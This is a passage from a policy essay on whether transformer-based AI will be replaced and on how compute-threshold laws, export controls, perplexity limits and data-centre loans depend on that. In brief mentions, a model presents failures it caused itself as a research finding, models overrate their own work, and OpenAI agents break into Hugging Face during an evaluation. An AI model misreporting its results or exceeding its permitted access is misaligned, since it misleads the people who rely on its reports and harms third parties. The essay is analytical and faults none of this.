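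Clinch River is Cohen's main example. By 1975, she said, it was clear that its planners' assumptions about electricity demand, uranium and reactor sales no longer held, but the government kept trying to build the plant for another eight years. As its cost rose, officials cut other breeder research to pay for it. Contractors all over the country had a share of the work, which gave many members of Congress a reason to protect it. A rule written before the contracts were, such as one to stop work if uranium fell below a certain price, might have ended the project sooner.

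In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known description of the general problem. Early on, people can still change a technology but do not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time they know, change is slow and expensive. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list the features he thought made a technology hard to change: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure.

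Collingridge was mainly concerned with harm to society, but planners who choose an architecture face the same dilemma. The 1985 committee on network protocols expected TCP to become expensive to replace, so it wanted the Pentagon to commit early.

His features indicate how much a wrong choice will cost. Clinch River had used $1.66 billion when the Senate ended it, while Intel dropped 157 nm light four years before it planned to use it in production. The features do not show which choices are wrong, since the wartime diffusion plant, light-water reactors and EUV machines all had them and succeeded.

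Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can judge how much to pay for without some forecast of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge denied that such forecasts were possible at an early stage. Croy adds that an urgent project may be right to give up flexibility. Groves's decision to build the diffusion plant, for example, was very hard to undo. Croy more modestly advises sponsors to pursue several designs where knowledge is scarce, and to make sure that some are easy to correct.

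### Forecasts that ignored the buyer

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, looked for warning signs in business forecasts in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, a Christian Science Monitor review, the book's main finding was that about 20% of the forecasts succeeded. Schnaars thought forecasters fell in love with a technology and forgot to ask who would buy it, whether it was much better than what people already had, and whether the benefit justified the price. In 1972, Goodyear predicted that moving pavements would be a $6 billion business by the 1980s.

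The 20% figure probably makes forecasters look worse than they were. Schnaars scored the forecasts in 1989, and one of his sources was Kahn and Wiener's book about the year 2000, whose forecasts still had eleven years to run. *How relevant are the lessons from Megamistakes*, a later blog post, lists picture phones among several of his failures that have since arrived in roughly the predicted form. Schnaars treated the fax machine as a late success, and *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a companion post, puts its sales at nearly 300,000 in 1987, after twenty years of disappointment. Schnaars also made an exception for computers, because even boastful forecasts about them had usually come true.

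His questions about buyers don't require hindsight, and they would have exposed weaknesses that the six signs miss. OSI's supporters had no good answer when customers asked why they should pay for it while TCP/IP was free. But the questions would also have counted against light-water reactors in the 1960s, when manufacturers often had to sell them at a loss.

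## Whether today's AI architecture will last

More than a billion people already use AI, so Schnaars's questions about buyers are easy to answer, but it is harder to say whether those people will still use the same design in five or ten years. The design has three layers (the transformer, reinforcement learning and agent software). Only the transformer existed in 2017, and its inventors built it for translation.

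### What has changed since 2017

The test for the four main developments since 2017 is whether they cost earlier equipment and training much of their value.

Scaling laws came in 2020, when researchers at OpenAI measured how a model's prediction error depends on its size. According to the podcast CoRecursive, the error falls as a power law in compute, data and the number of adjustable values, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same fraction. If the fraction is 0.9, an error of 1.00 falls to 0.90 with ten times the compute, 0.81 with a hundred times and 0.73 with a thousand times. Developers could use the laws to predict how much they would gain from a bigger model of the same design.

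Mixture-of-experts models added a new component to the transformer. An ordinary transformer uses all of its adjustable values to process every piece of text. A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. The model can then store much more knowledge at the same running cost. Developers kept the rest of the transformer, the chips and the training method.

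Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the hardest to classify. In 2024 OpenAI began large-scale training of models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that abilities began to improve faster at about that time. It cannot isolate the cause, because developers also began using more compute on each answer. On one benchmark, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools, progress did not speed up.

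The new training method changed where progress came from. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better at predicting text than GPT-4 had been almost three years earlier. Nearly all the improvement in between came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning. A 2023 forecast that progress would come from ever larger text predictors would have been wrong about the next few years. Still, reasoning models start from a transformer trained on text, so the earlier investment kept its value.

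Agents added software around the model without changing the model's design. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison dates agents' breakthrough in coding to November 2025, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 became noticeably more useful.

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, as the source of the model's knowledge. Later training lets the model reach that knowledge, and agent software lets it apply it. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness one simple process, training a compressor on a very large body of data. A compressor is equivalent to a predictor because a program that can predict what is likely to come next can give the likely pieces short codes.

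By the strict test, all four developments extended the 2017 design. Reinforcement learning came closest to being a new architecture because it changed how developers use compute to make models more capable.

### The case that it will last

The design is still producing results that few people expected from it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reports that physicists chosen by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version in November, when OpenAI had still not released the 1,147-page written proof.

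Progress is also fast on longer, more ordinary tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In early 2026, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* discussed a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

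Forecasters who trusted the older trend were too cautious. METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on its early-2026 update, explains that results from the newer models suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of what METR found.

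The third kind of evidence concerns pretraining, which many people had thought was nearing its limits. In November, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models. Raschka explains that this is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to each correct next piece of text, so a lower score is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next piece of text.

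In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted a line to these scores. The score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown, so bigger models alone probably do not explain the faster fall.

The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI tested its models on a small sample of its own code, and after GPT-4 it changed how it splits text into pieces, which can shift the scores. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden bend is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Broader indices of ability have not bent in the same way. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's tentative explanation is that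 models differ in how well they use the extra text they can write while working on a problem.

Even with those reservations, the figures are evidence that the oldest layer is not exhausted. They do not show how long the improvement will continue. 157 nm lithography also seemed to be progressing well two years before Intel dropped it.

### The case that it will be replaced

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research that included a survey (AAAI, 2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. More than 60% also expected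 human-like reasoning to need a large share of symbolic methods, which descend from the kind of logic that ICOT used.

*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 67% of the survey's 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Most therefore had no stake in the companies' success, but also no access to what the companies were testing. Part of their forecast now looks wrong. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, with important gaps. Symbolic methods have not taken over the reasoning, although proof-checking programs now verify the results. But the survey asked about scaling, and much of the progress since then has come from new kinds of training, so the respondents could say they were right about scale alone.

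Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, has made the most specific technical argument against today's architecture. He argues that a model that writes one piece of text at a time can make a mistake at each piece, and then continues from text that contains the mistake. If each piece carries a 0.1% risk of a fatal mistake, the model has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 pieces without one, and less than a 0.01% chance of getting through 10,000. LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world. He wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data to predict what will happen in an abstract model of the world, rather than predict the next word or pixel.

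LeCun's arithmetic depends on models being unable to recover from mistakes. Reasoning models often detect an error and backtrack, and agents run their code and detect when it fails, so a model can now complete tasks that require far more than 10,000 pieces of text. That part of his argument has not held up. His point about the physical world has been tested much less, because mathematics, coding and Mollick's definition of AGI all exclude it.

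Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own AI company, told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because compute keeps growing while there is only one internet to learn from. In 2025 he said that the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and that models still generalise much worse than people do. OpenAI's figures for 2026 show that pretraining has sped up, which contradicts the simplest reading of his first claim. The figures fit a return to research fairly well if the gains came from new ideas.

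China's government has hedged more than Western companies have. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, a report from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a state-led plan that funds both large language models and other approaches, including brain-inspired designs. It warns that Western developers may struggle to switch to an alternative if language models disappoint. Since then, the Chinese systems that have attracted attention abroad have also been language models. One of them, GLM-5.3, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a test described in *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The other approaches have not yet produced a competitor, though China's funding keeps them available.

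The best current evidence that a new architecture will replace today's is the work that today's models do badly. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and graded them as the group would grade an employee. In October, the leading models met 65% of the requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit so low that 22% of its test runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

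Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and rate their own output above better human work.

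*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the benchmark trend with data from inside the companies. Extended to September 2026, the trend implies that models can complete tasks that would take a person 26.7 hours. OpenAI's estimate for its own work is about 12 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and Google's is about 9 minutes, so the trend figure is 133 and 177 times as long. Matching the comparison to the specific models narrows the gaps to 33 and 41 times. However, in the same OpenAI data, its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The models can often do long tasks, but not yet reliably.

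Whether this points to a successor depends on why the models fall short. Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each attempt, which is easy for a proof or a program and hard for a research plan. Models are weakest where scoring is hardest, so the cause may be the design itself. Or developers may not have found good ways to score judgement yet. The leading score rose from 65% to 82% within weeks, which favours the second explanation if Epoch AI's two rounds are comparable.

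### The six warning signs

The signs from the earlier cases can be applied to AI, although most of them did not separate the failures from the successes.

| Sign | Does today's AI show it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Promoter is also judge | Partly | Companies publish their own scores, but METR and Epoch AI test the models too |
| Special equipment must outrun an ordinary product | No | AI chips are now a mass product, and nothing cheaper does the same job |
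| One unproved component | Partly | Current uses need none, but general intelligence may need better judgement |
| Eventual winner known but marked down | Unknown | LeCun's designs and China's brain-inspired ones are candidates |
| Fixed demonstration date | No | No sponsor's deadline forces a choice of design |
| No funded rival and no stopping rule | Partly | Rivals receive some money, but nobody has fixed a point at which to switch |

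Today's AI differs most clearly from the Fifth Generation project in its hardware. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, compares today's boom with that of the 1980s, when firms built specialized machines in small numbers and general-purpose computers overtook them. Today some of the world's richest companies make the specialized chips. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, new AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

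Soon after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, when some people were losing faith in scaling, Senator described three ways the boom could end: disillusionment, a gradual settling into realistic uses, or an "explosion" in which the technology meets or exceeds expectations. The results of 2026 have made disillusionment less likely than it looked then. The boom of the 1980s had centred on expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. By Senator's account, those rules survived as features of ordinary database software. Transformers could similarly survive as one part of a different system.

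Only the last sign in the table was common among the failures and absent from the successes. AI shows half of it, because private investors have no agreed test for when to move their money to another design. However, they can withdraw that money at any time, which ICOT's sponsor found hard to do.

### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Most of the displaced designs lost before anyone depended on them. Today's AI architecture resembles TCP/IP in 1985 more than OSI, because it works, people use it, and engineers improve it every month. Firms also compete, so one that found a better design would have good reason to adopt it, and its rivals would have to follow. Firms are therefore less likely than a ministry was to stick with an inferior design for long.

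Having many users protects the transformer less than it protected the QWERTY keyboard. Typists had to relearn a skill to switch keyboards, but someone who talks to an AI model in plain language could switch to a different architecture without noticing. Developers are tied more closely to their chips, software and data centres, but many possible successors would still work by multiplying large tables of numbers and could run on the same chips. Replacing the transformer might therefore be easier than replacing the light-water reactor, and less would be lost.

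Competition also produces less variety than the number of firms suggests, as Dasgupta and Maskin's model predicts. Senator counted the papers at AAAI's annual conference whose titles mention large language models:

| Conference | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 |
| 2024 | 72 |
| 2025 | 264 |

In November 2026 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI and Anthropic had each had one roughly twofold speed-up, and that both probably came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. OpenAI's came in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. If that is right, the two companies are following the same route a year apart, and a limit that stopped one would probably stop the other.

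Small tests may also fail to reveal a better design. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers in which mixture-of-experts models give an efficiency gain of 1.1 times in a training run of 10^20 FLOP but four times in one of 10^25. A rival that is slightly worse than the transformer in a university's experiment could be much better in a run that uses a hundred thousand times as much compute. Parallel development works best when prototypes are cheap, but a fair prototype of a new architecture may be very expensive.

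AI systems may change the odds that today's architecture lasts by searching for new architectures themselves. AI already helps to design its successors, which an automated highway could not do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's view that AI probably drove much of the speed-up, though METR had no decisive evidence. Nostalgebraist's explanation, that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reasoning training, would fit the same figures even if AI had not helped. OpenAI's Pachocki wrote that fundamental advances in pretraining could arrive in an "avalanche" as soon as 2027.

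Faster research could shorten or lengthen the life of the transformer. Engineers looking for a successor to 193 nm lithography instead extended it by putting water between the lens and the wafer, because improvements to an existing design can use everything already built around it. People and AI systems doing AI research have the same incentive to improve the transformer.

### A cautious estimate

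For this estimate, today's AI architecture counts as displaced if, at the end of 2031, the most capable AI systems no longer start from a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text.

The earlier cases suggest a risk of roughly 11% to 29% over five years for an unproven design. Today's design already works at full scale, which might halve the yearly risk. But AI could double the speed of research, fitting ten years' worth of attempts at a successor into five. These factors of two are both guesses, and together they would leave the range unchanged.

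A rough check uses only the transformer's age. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how much longer something will last when its lifespan is unknown. If the present is equally likely to fall at any point in its life, the chance that it lasts at least another t years is its age divided by the sum of its age and t. The transformer is nine years old, so its chance of lasting five more is 9/14, or 64%, which leaves a 36% risk of displacement within that time. The rule does not account for anything known about AI, including that recurrent neural networks, which the transformer replaced in translation, led that field for only about three years.

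These figures support a risk of about 10% to 35% that another design will lead by the end of 2031. If a working design reduces the risk by much more than half, the true figure could be below 10%. If AI speeds up research several times over and much of that effort goes into new designs, it could be above 35%. The forecast is about which design leads, so it could hold even if the 76% in the AAAI survey are right about general intelligence.

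Developers are more likely to add to the transformer than to replace it. Since 2017 they have added agent software and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, both of which changed what models can do. If such additions keep arriving at random at an average rate of two every nine years, the chance of at least one more by the end of 2031 is about 67%. Another addition would leave the transformer in place but could still undermine a law that uses training compute to judge models.

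## AI policies that assume today's architecture, 2023–2026

The European Union's AI Act, which identifies the most powerful models by their training compute, came into force on 1 August 2024. Six weeks later, on 12 September, OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that solved more mathematics problems when it used more compute to answer each one.

Governments had good reason to base rules on training compute, because scaling laws had made it a useful guide to a model's ability. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That month, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that new laws in several countries largely assumed that AI would improve through bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to reasoning. Caputo also saw signs that pretraining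 was reaching its limits. Results from 2026 suggest otherwise, but the laws' assumption is a problem either way, because models now also improve by other means.

Four policies and one kind of investment depend on today's architecture.

| Commitment | What has to stay true | What would break it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^25 FLOP | Training compute tracks ability | Longer reasoning, more efficient training | European Commission |
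| California's SB 53, 10^26 FLOP | Dangerous models need more than 10^26 FLOP | The same | State legislature |
| US chip export controls | Strong AI needs many advanced chips in one place | Efficient training, scattered data centres, different chips | Commerce Department |
| OpenAI's perplexity limits | New abilities come from better text prediction | Reinforcement learning, or models that do not predict text | The companies that adopt them |
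| Data-centre loans | Demand for the site outlasts the debt | A design that needs fewer or different chips | Lender and borrower, by agreement |

### What the European and Californian laws say

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Article 51 puts a model in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total.

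Exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is harmless despite the compute used, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 lists better algorithms among the reasons for changing it.

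California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model solely by whether its training used more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers of these models must report critical safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state's technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

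Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, so a company cannot avoid them by moving compute from pretraining to a later stage of training. They do not count the compute the finished model uses to answer questions.

### A small model that reasons for longer

A model can use extra compute on a question by writing a longer chain of reasoning or by making many attempts. Suppose it has a 5% chance of solving a hard programming problem on each attempt, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. With 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99%, without further training.

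*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives an example of how inference scaling affects laws that use training-compute thresholds. A developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. Someone then runs it with 10,000 times the usual compute per answer, and it performs like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

Ord cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute improves results as much as three to ten times more pretraining compute. Increasing inference compute 10,000-fold, which is four tenfold steps, would therefore be equivalent to between 81 and 10,000 times more pretraining. Ord's example of a thousandfold gain implies about 5.6 times more pretraining per step. The same calculation gives the extra inference compute the small model would need to reach the equivalent of each legal threshold.

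| Pretraining gain per tenfold step | To match a model at 10^25 FLOP | To match a model at 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 125 times more | about 16,000 times more |
| 5.6 times | about 22 times more | about 460 times more |
| 10 times | 10 times more | 100 times more |

These are small amounts of compute in absolute terms. Suppose an ordinary answer from this model takes 2 × 10^14 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would finish it in a fifth of a second, and would take about 33 minutes to produce an answer that uses 10,000 times the compute. A hundred such chips could produce a thousand of the long answers in under six hours. Training a model with 10^27 FLOP would occupy 10,000 of these chips for more than three years.

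The shortcut suits someone with a few important questions. After about 500 million long answers, the extra compute would exceed the compute used in the large training run, so a company serving the public would do better to train the bigger model. But criminals planning one attack may need only a few hundred answers.

The gains from using more compute when a model runs also level off, often after a few tenfold increases, and they are largest on tasks where a computer can check the result. But developers keep increasing the amount of compute a model can use. OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Ord thought that OpenAI's research tool based on o3 might well outperform a system pretrained with 10^26 FLOP while remaining below that level itself. The European code of practice for advanced models now requires developers to account for the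 compute used when a model runs as part of their risk assessments. That helps with models already above the threshold, but not with a small model that nobody has designated.

### Frontier models below the threshold

More efficient training causes the same problem from the other direction. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), written under a pseudonym, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

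In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. McCandlish said the rules did not cover the incident because they relied on the 10^26 threshold alone. Anthropic had supported SB 53's threshold as a starting point, and since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

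A lower compute threshold would temporarily bring many of these models under the law. If the compute developers need for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would offset about two years of that decline.

### A cheap first filter

Thresholds still have the advantage of being cheap, and they let developers know before spending money on a model whether the law will apply to it. If a regulator faced 1,000 new models in a year and a thorough test cost $200,000, testing them all would cost $200 million. A threshold that left 20 models to test would cut that to $4 million, and the makers of the other 980 would have no paperwork.

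Despite the worked example, Ord does not want to abandon thresholds, because models with the most training compute also benefit from longer reasoning and are still likely to be the most capable. On this view, a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look.

A compute threshold used as a first filter should be set low, because leaving a dangerous model untested is worse than paying to test a harmless one. This favours 10^25 operations over 10^26.

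Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, criticizing any rule based only on the model. They argue that capability gains increasingly come from outside the base model, and that a developer testing the model before release cannot foresee all of them. They divide these gains into three groups.

- Inference gains come from extra compute at use. With a new technique of this kind, a Qwen model with only four billion adjustable values matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini.
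- Systems gains come from software and tools around the model. Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and became the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gains come from restricted data or equipment, such as a government's files on undisclosed software flaws. In earlier research, specialised data sets improved results as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute.

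Gains from the systems built around AI models are the hardest for a regulator to contain, because a method that works can be freely shared and easily copied. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built an elaborate attack system around Anthropic's Claude Code.

Google DeepMind employs most of the paper's authors and would benefit if some duties moved from model developers to the companies that build on their models. The paper does not propose dropping rules on models, though, and it accepts that a better base model multiplies what people can build around it. It proposes adding rules for the systems built on models, the companies that provide those systems, AI agents and cloud services. These rules would survive a change of architecture better than a FLOP count, but each requires a regulator to watch many more companies.

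### Export controls and remote access

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, loosening and tightening the rules at different times. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended BIS's presumption that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, and introduced case-by-case review. In May, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, BIS confirmed that companies headquartered in China need a licence even for chips they use in other countries.

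Chinese companies could still get remote access to chips by renting them in data centres owned by others, for example in Malaysia. BIS (2026) described its November rule as a way to stop such arrangements from getting around the limits on shipments. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips since 19 November if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American customers.

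"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 chips. At full speed with 16-bit numbers, these chips would perform 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, reaching 10^25 FLOP in about five months and 10^26 in a little over four years. Real training runs are perhaps half as fast.

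A Chinese developer just under the limit could therefore cross the European threshold within a year, but not the Californian one. That looked like a wide safety margin when frontier models seemed to need well over 10^26 FLOP. The margin looks narrower after McCandlish's disclosure, although a Chinese developer would also have to match Anthropic's efficiency, and would need more than chips to do so.

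Longer reasoning also weakens the controls because separate answers can be produced on thousands of separate machines, while a large training run works best with all its chips in one place. The rule adds data centres together only if they are linked to share work. Ord expects chip controls, data-centre monitoring and rules requiring cloud companies to identify customers to work less well as more of the compute goes into answers.

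Nvidia's H20 chip had already exposed a related weakness in US export controls. Nvidia designed it for China, with too little arithmetic speed to need a licence under the rules of the time. But a chip running a trained model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and the H20's memory was faster than that of the more powerful H100. The US government noticed this and told Nvidia in April 2025 that it would need a licence to export the chip to China. A new AI architecture with different hardware needs could create a similar gap.

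BIS can close such gaps quickly. It filed the remote-access rule on 16 November, put it into force three days later, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. But acting this quickly can create uncertainty for companies. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system and also controlled the weights (the adjustable numbers) of some models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally remove most of it until November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that in the meantime companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

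### Limits based on perplexity

If compute no longer tracks ability well, regulators and companies could measure something closer to the model itself. When OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures in November 2026, Pachocki proposed using them to set "common limits". Developers would agree on a level of text prediction that no one may pass until they have reached a concrete safety milestone. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

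Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki as expecting models to gain further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics was at about 0.76. At the 2026 pace, log-perplexity falls from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute, the model's FLOP count falls but its perplexity stays the same. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes preferred perplexity to compute because of this advantage.

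Davidmanheim objected that each company cuts text into pieces, called tokens, in its own way, so error per token is not comparable between companies. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 90. If one company cuts the passage into 100 tokens, its model scores 0.90 per token. If the other cuts it into 130, its model scores 0.69 and appears to have reached the limit. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so it would be at a disadvantage. OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment was easy and that Pachocki had not made a specific proposal. Measuring error per character, for example, would remove this difference, but companies would still have to agree on a shared test text and keep it out of their training data.

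The deeper problem is reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised perplexity as a research tool but argued against basing a limit on it, and he published Anthropic's own curve. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, compares four OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

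| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed in 2024 to stop at a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a minimum for its abilities but no maximum. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

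According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic worries that a limit would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the waiting time to find better training methods. Progress could then jump when the limit was lifted.

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measurements: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants outside auditors working inside the companies. This approach would cope much better with a change of architecture, because an auditor could still test what a model built on LeCun's ideas does, even though it might have no text perplexity to report. It would be less precise, because perplexity is a single number and there is no agreed way to measure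 how much AI speeds up research.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the choice of measure, and Pachocki had already allowed for "other measurements" besides perplexity. Their positions are therefore closer than the exchange suggests. Any such agreement would be voluntary, so companies could improve or abandon the measure within weeks.

### Borrowing for data centres

Data-centre loans commit money to an architecture before the result is known, although they are not policies. In October 2025, for example, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl set up a $27 billion venture to build a data-centre campus in Louisiana. Investors lent much of the money through bonds that run until 2049, while Meta's first lease runs for only four years, with options to extend. Meta reduced the lenders' risk by guaranteeing part of the campus's value for the first 16 years.

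The risk comes from debt that lasts longer than the chips it pays for. Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre, spends $6 billion on chips that last five years and $4 billion on buildings that last twenty, and repays $1 billion a year. After four years it owes $6 billion. If values fall evenly, the chips are worth $1.2 billion and the buildings $3.2 billion, which leaves the lender $1.6 billion short. As long as customers keep renting the chips, the income covers the gap. If a new design makes the chips worthless after four years, the shortfall is $2.8 billion.

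Many successors to the transformer could run on the same chips, so a change of architecture would not necessarily leave data centers idle. A successor that needed a tenth of the compute might reduce demand for data centers, or might make AI so cheap that people used more of it. Location is a separate risk. Ord points out that answering questions, unlike training, does not need one giant site, so a remote campus built for large training runs could lose its premium even if the transformer is not replaced.

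Lenders can reduce the exposure by matching the repayment period for each part of the loan to the useful life of what it buys. If the company repays the money for the chips over five years and the money for the buildings over ten, it owes $3.6 billion after four years, less than the $4.4 billion the assets are worth. But its repayments start at $1.6 billion a year, 60% more than before. Regulators could also require banks and insurers to disclose how much they have lent against AI chips, which would show who loses if the bet fails but would not make any loan safer.

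### Remedies and their costs

A capability trigger applies legal duties to a model based on what it can do, regardless of its design. The FCC's television contest worked this way, leaving the method to the companies. The AI Act already allows the Commission to rely on capabilities, but Ord notes that SB 53 has no such provision.

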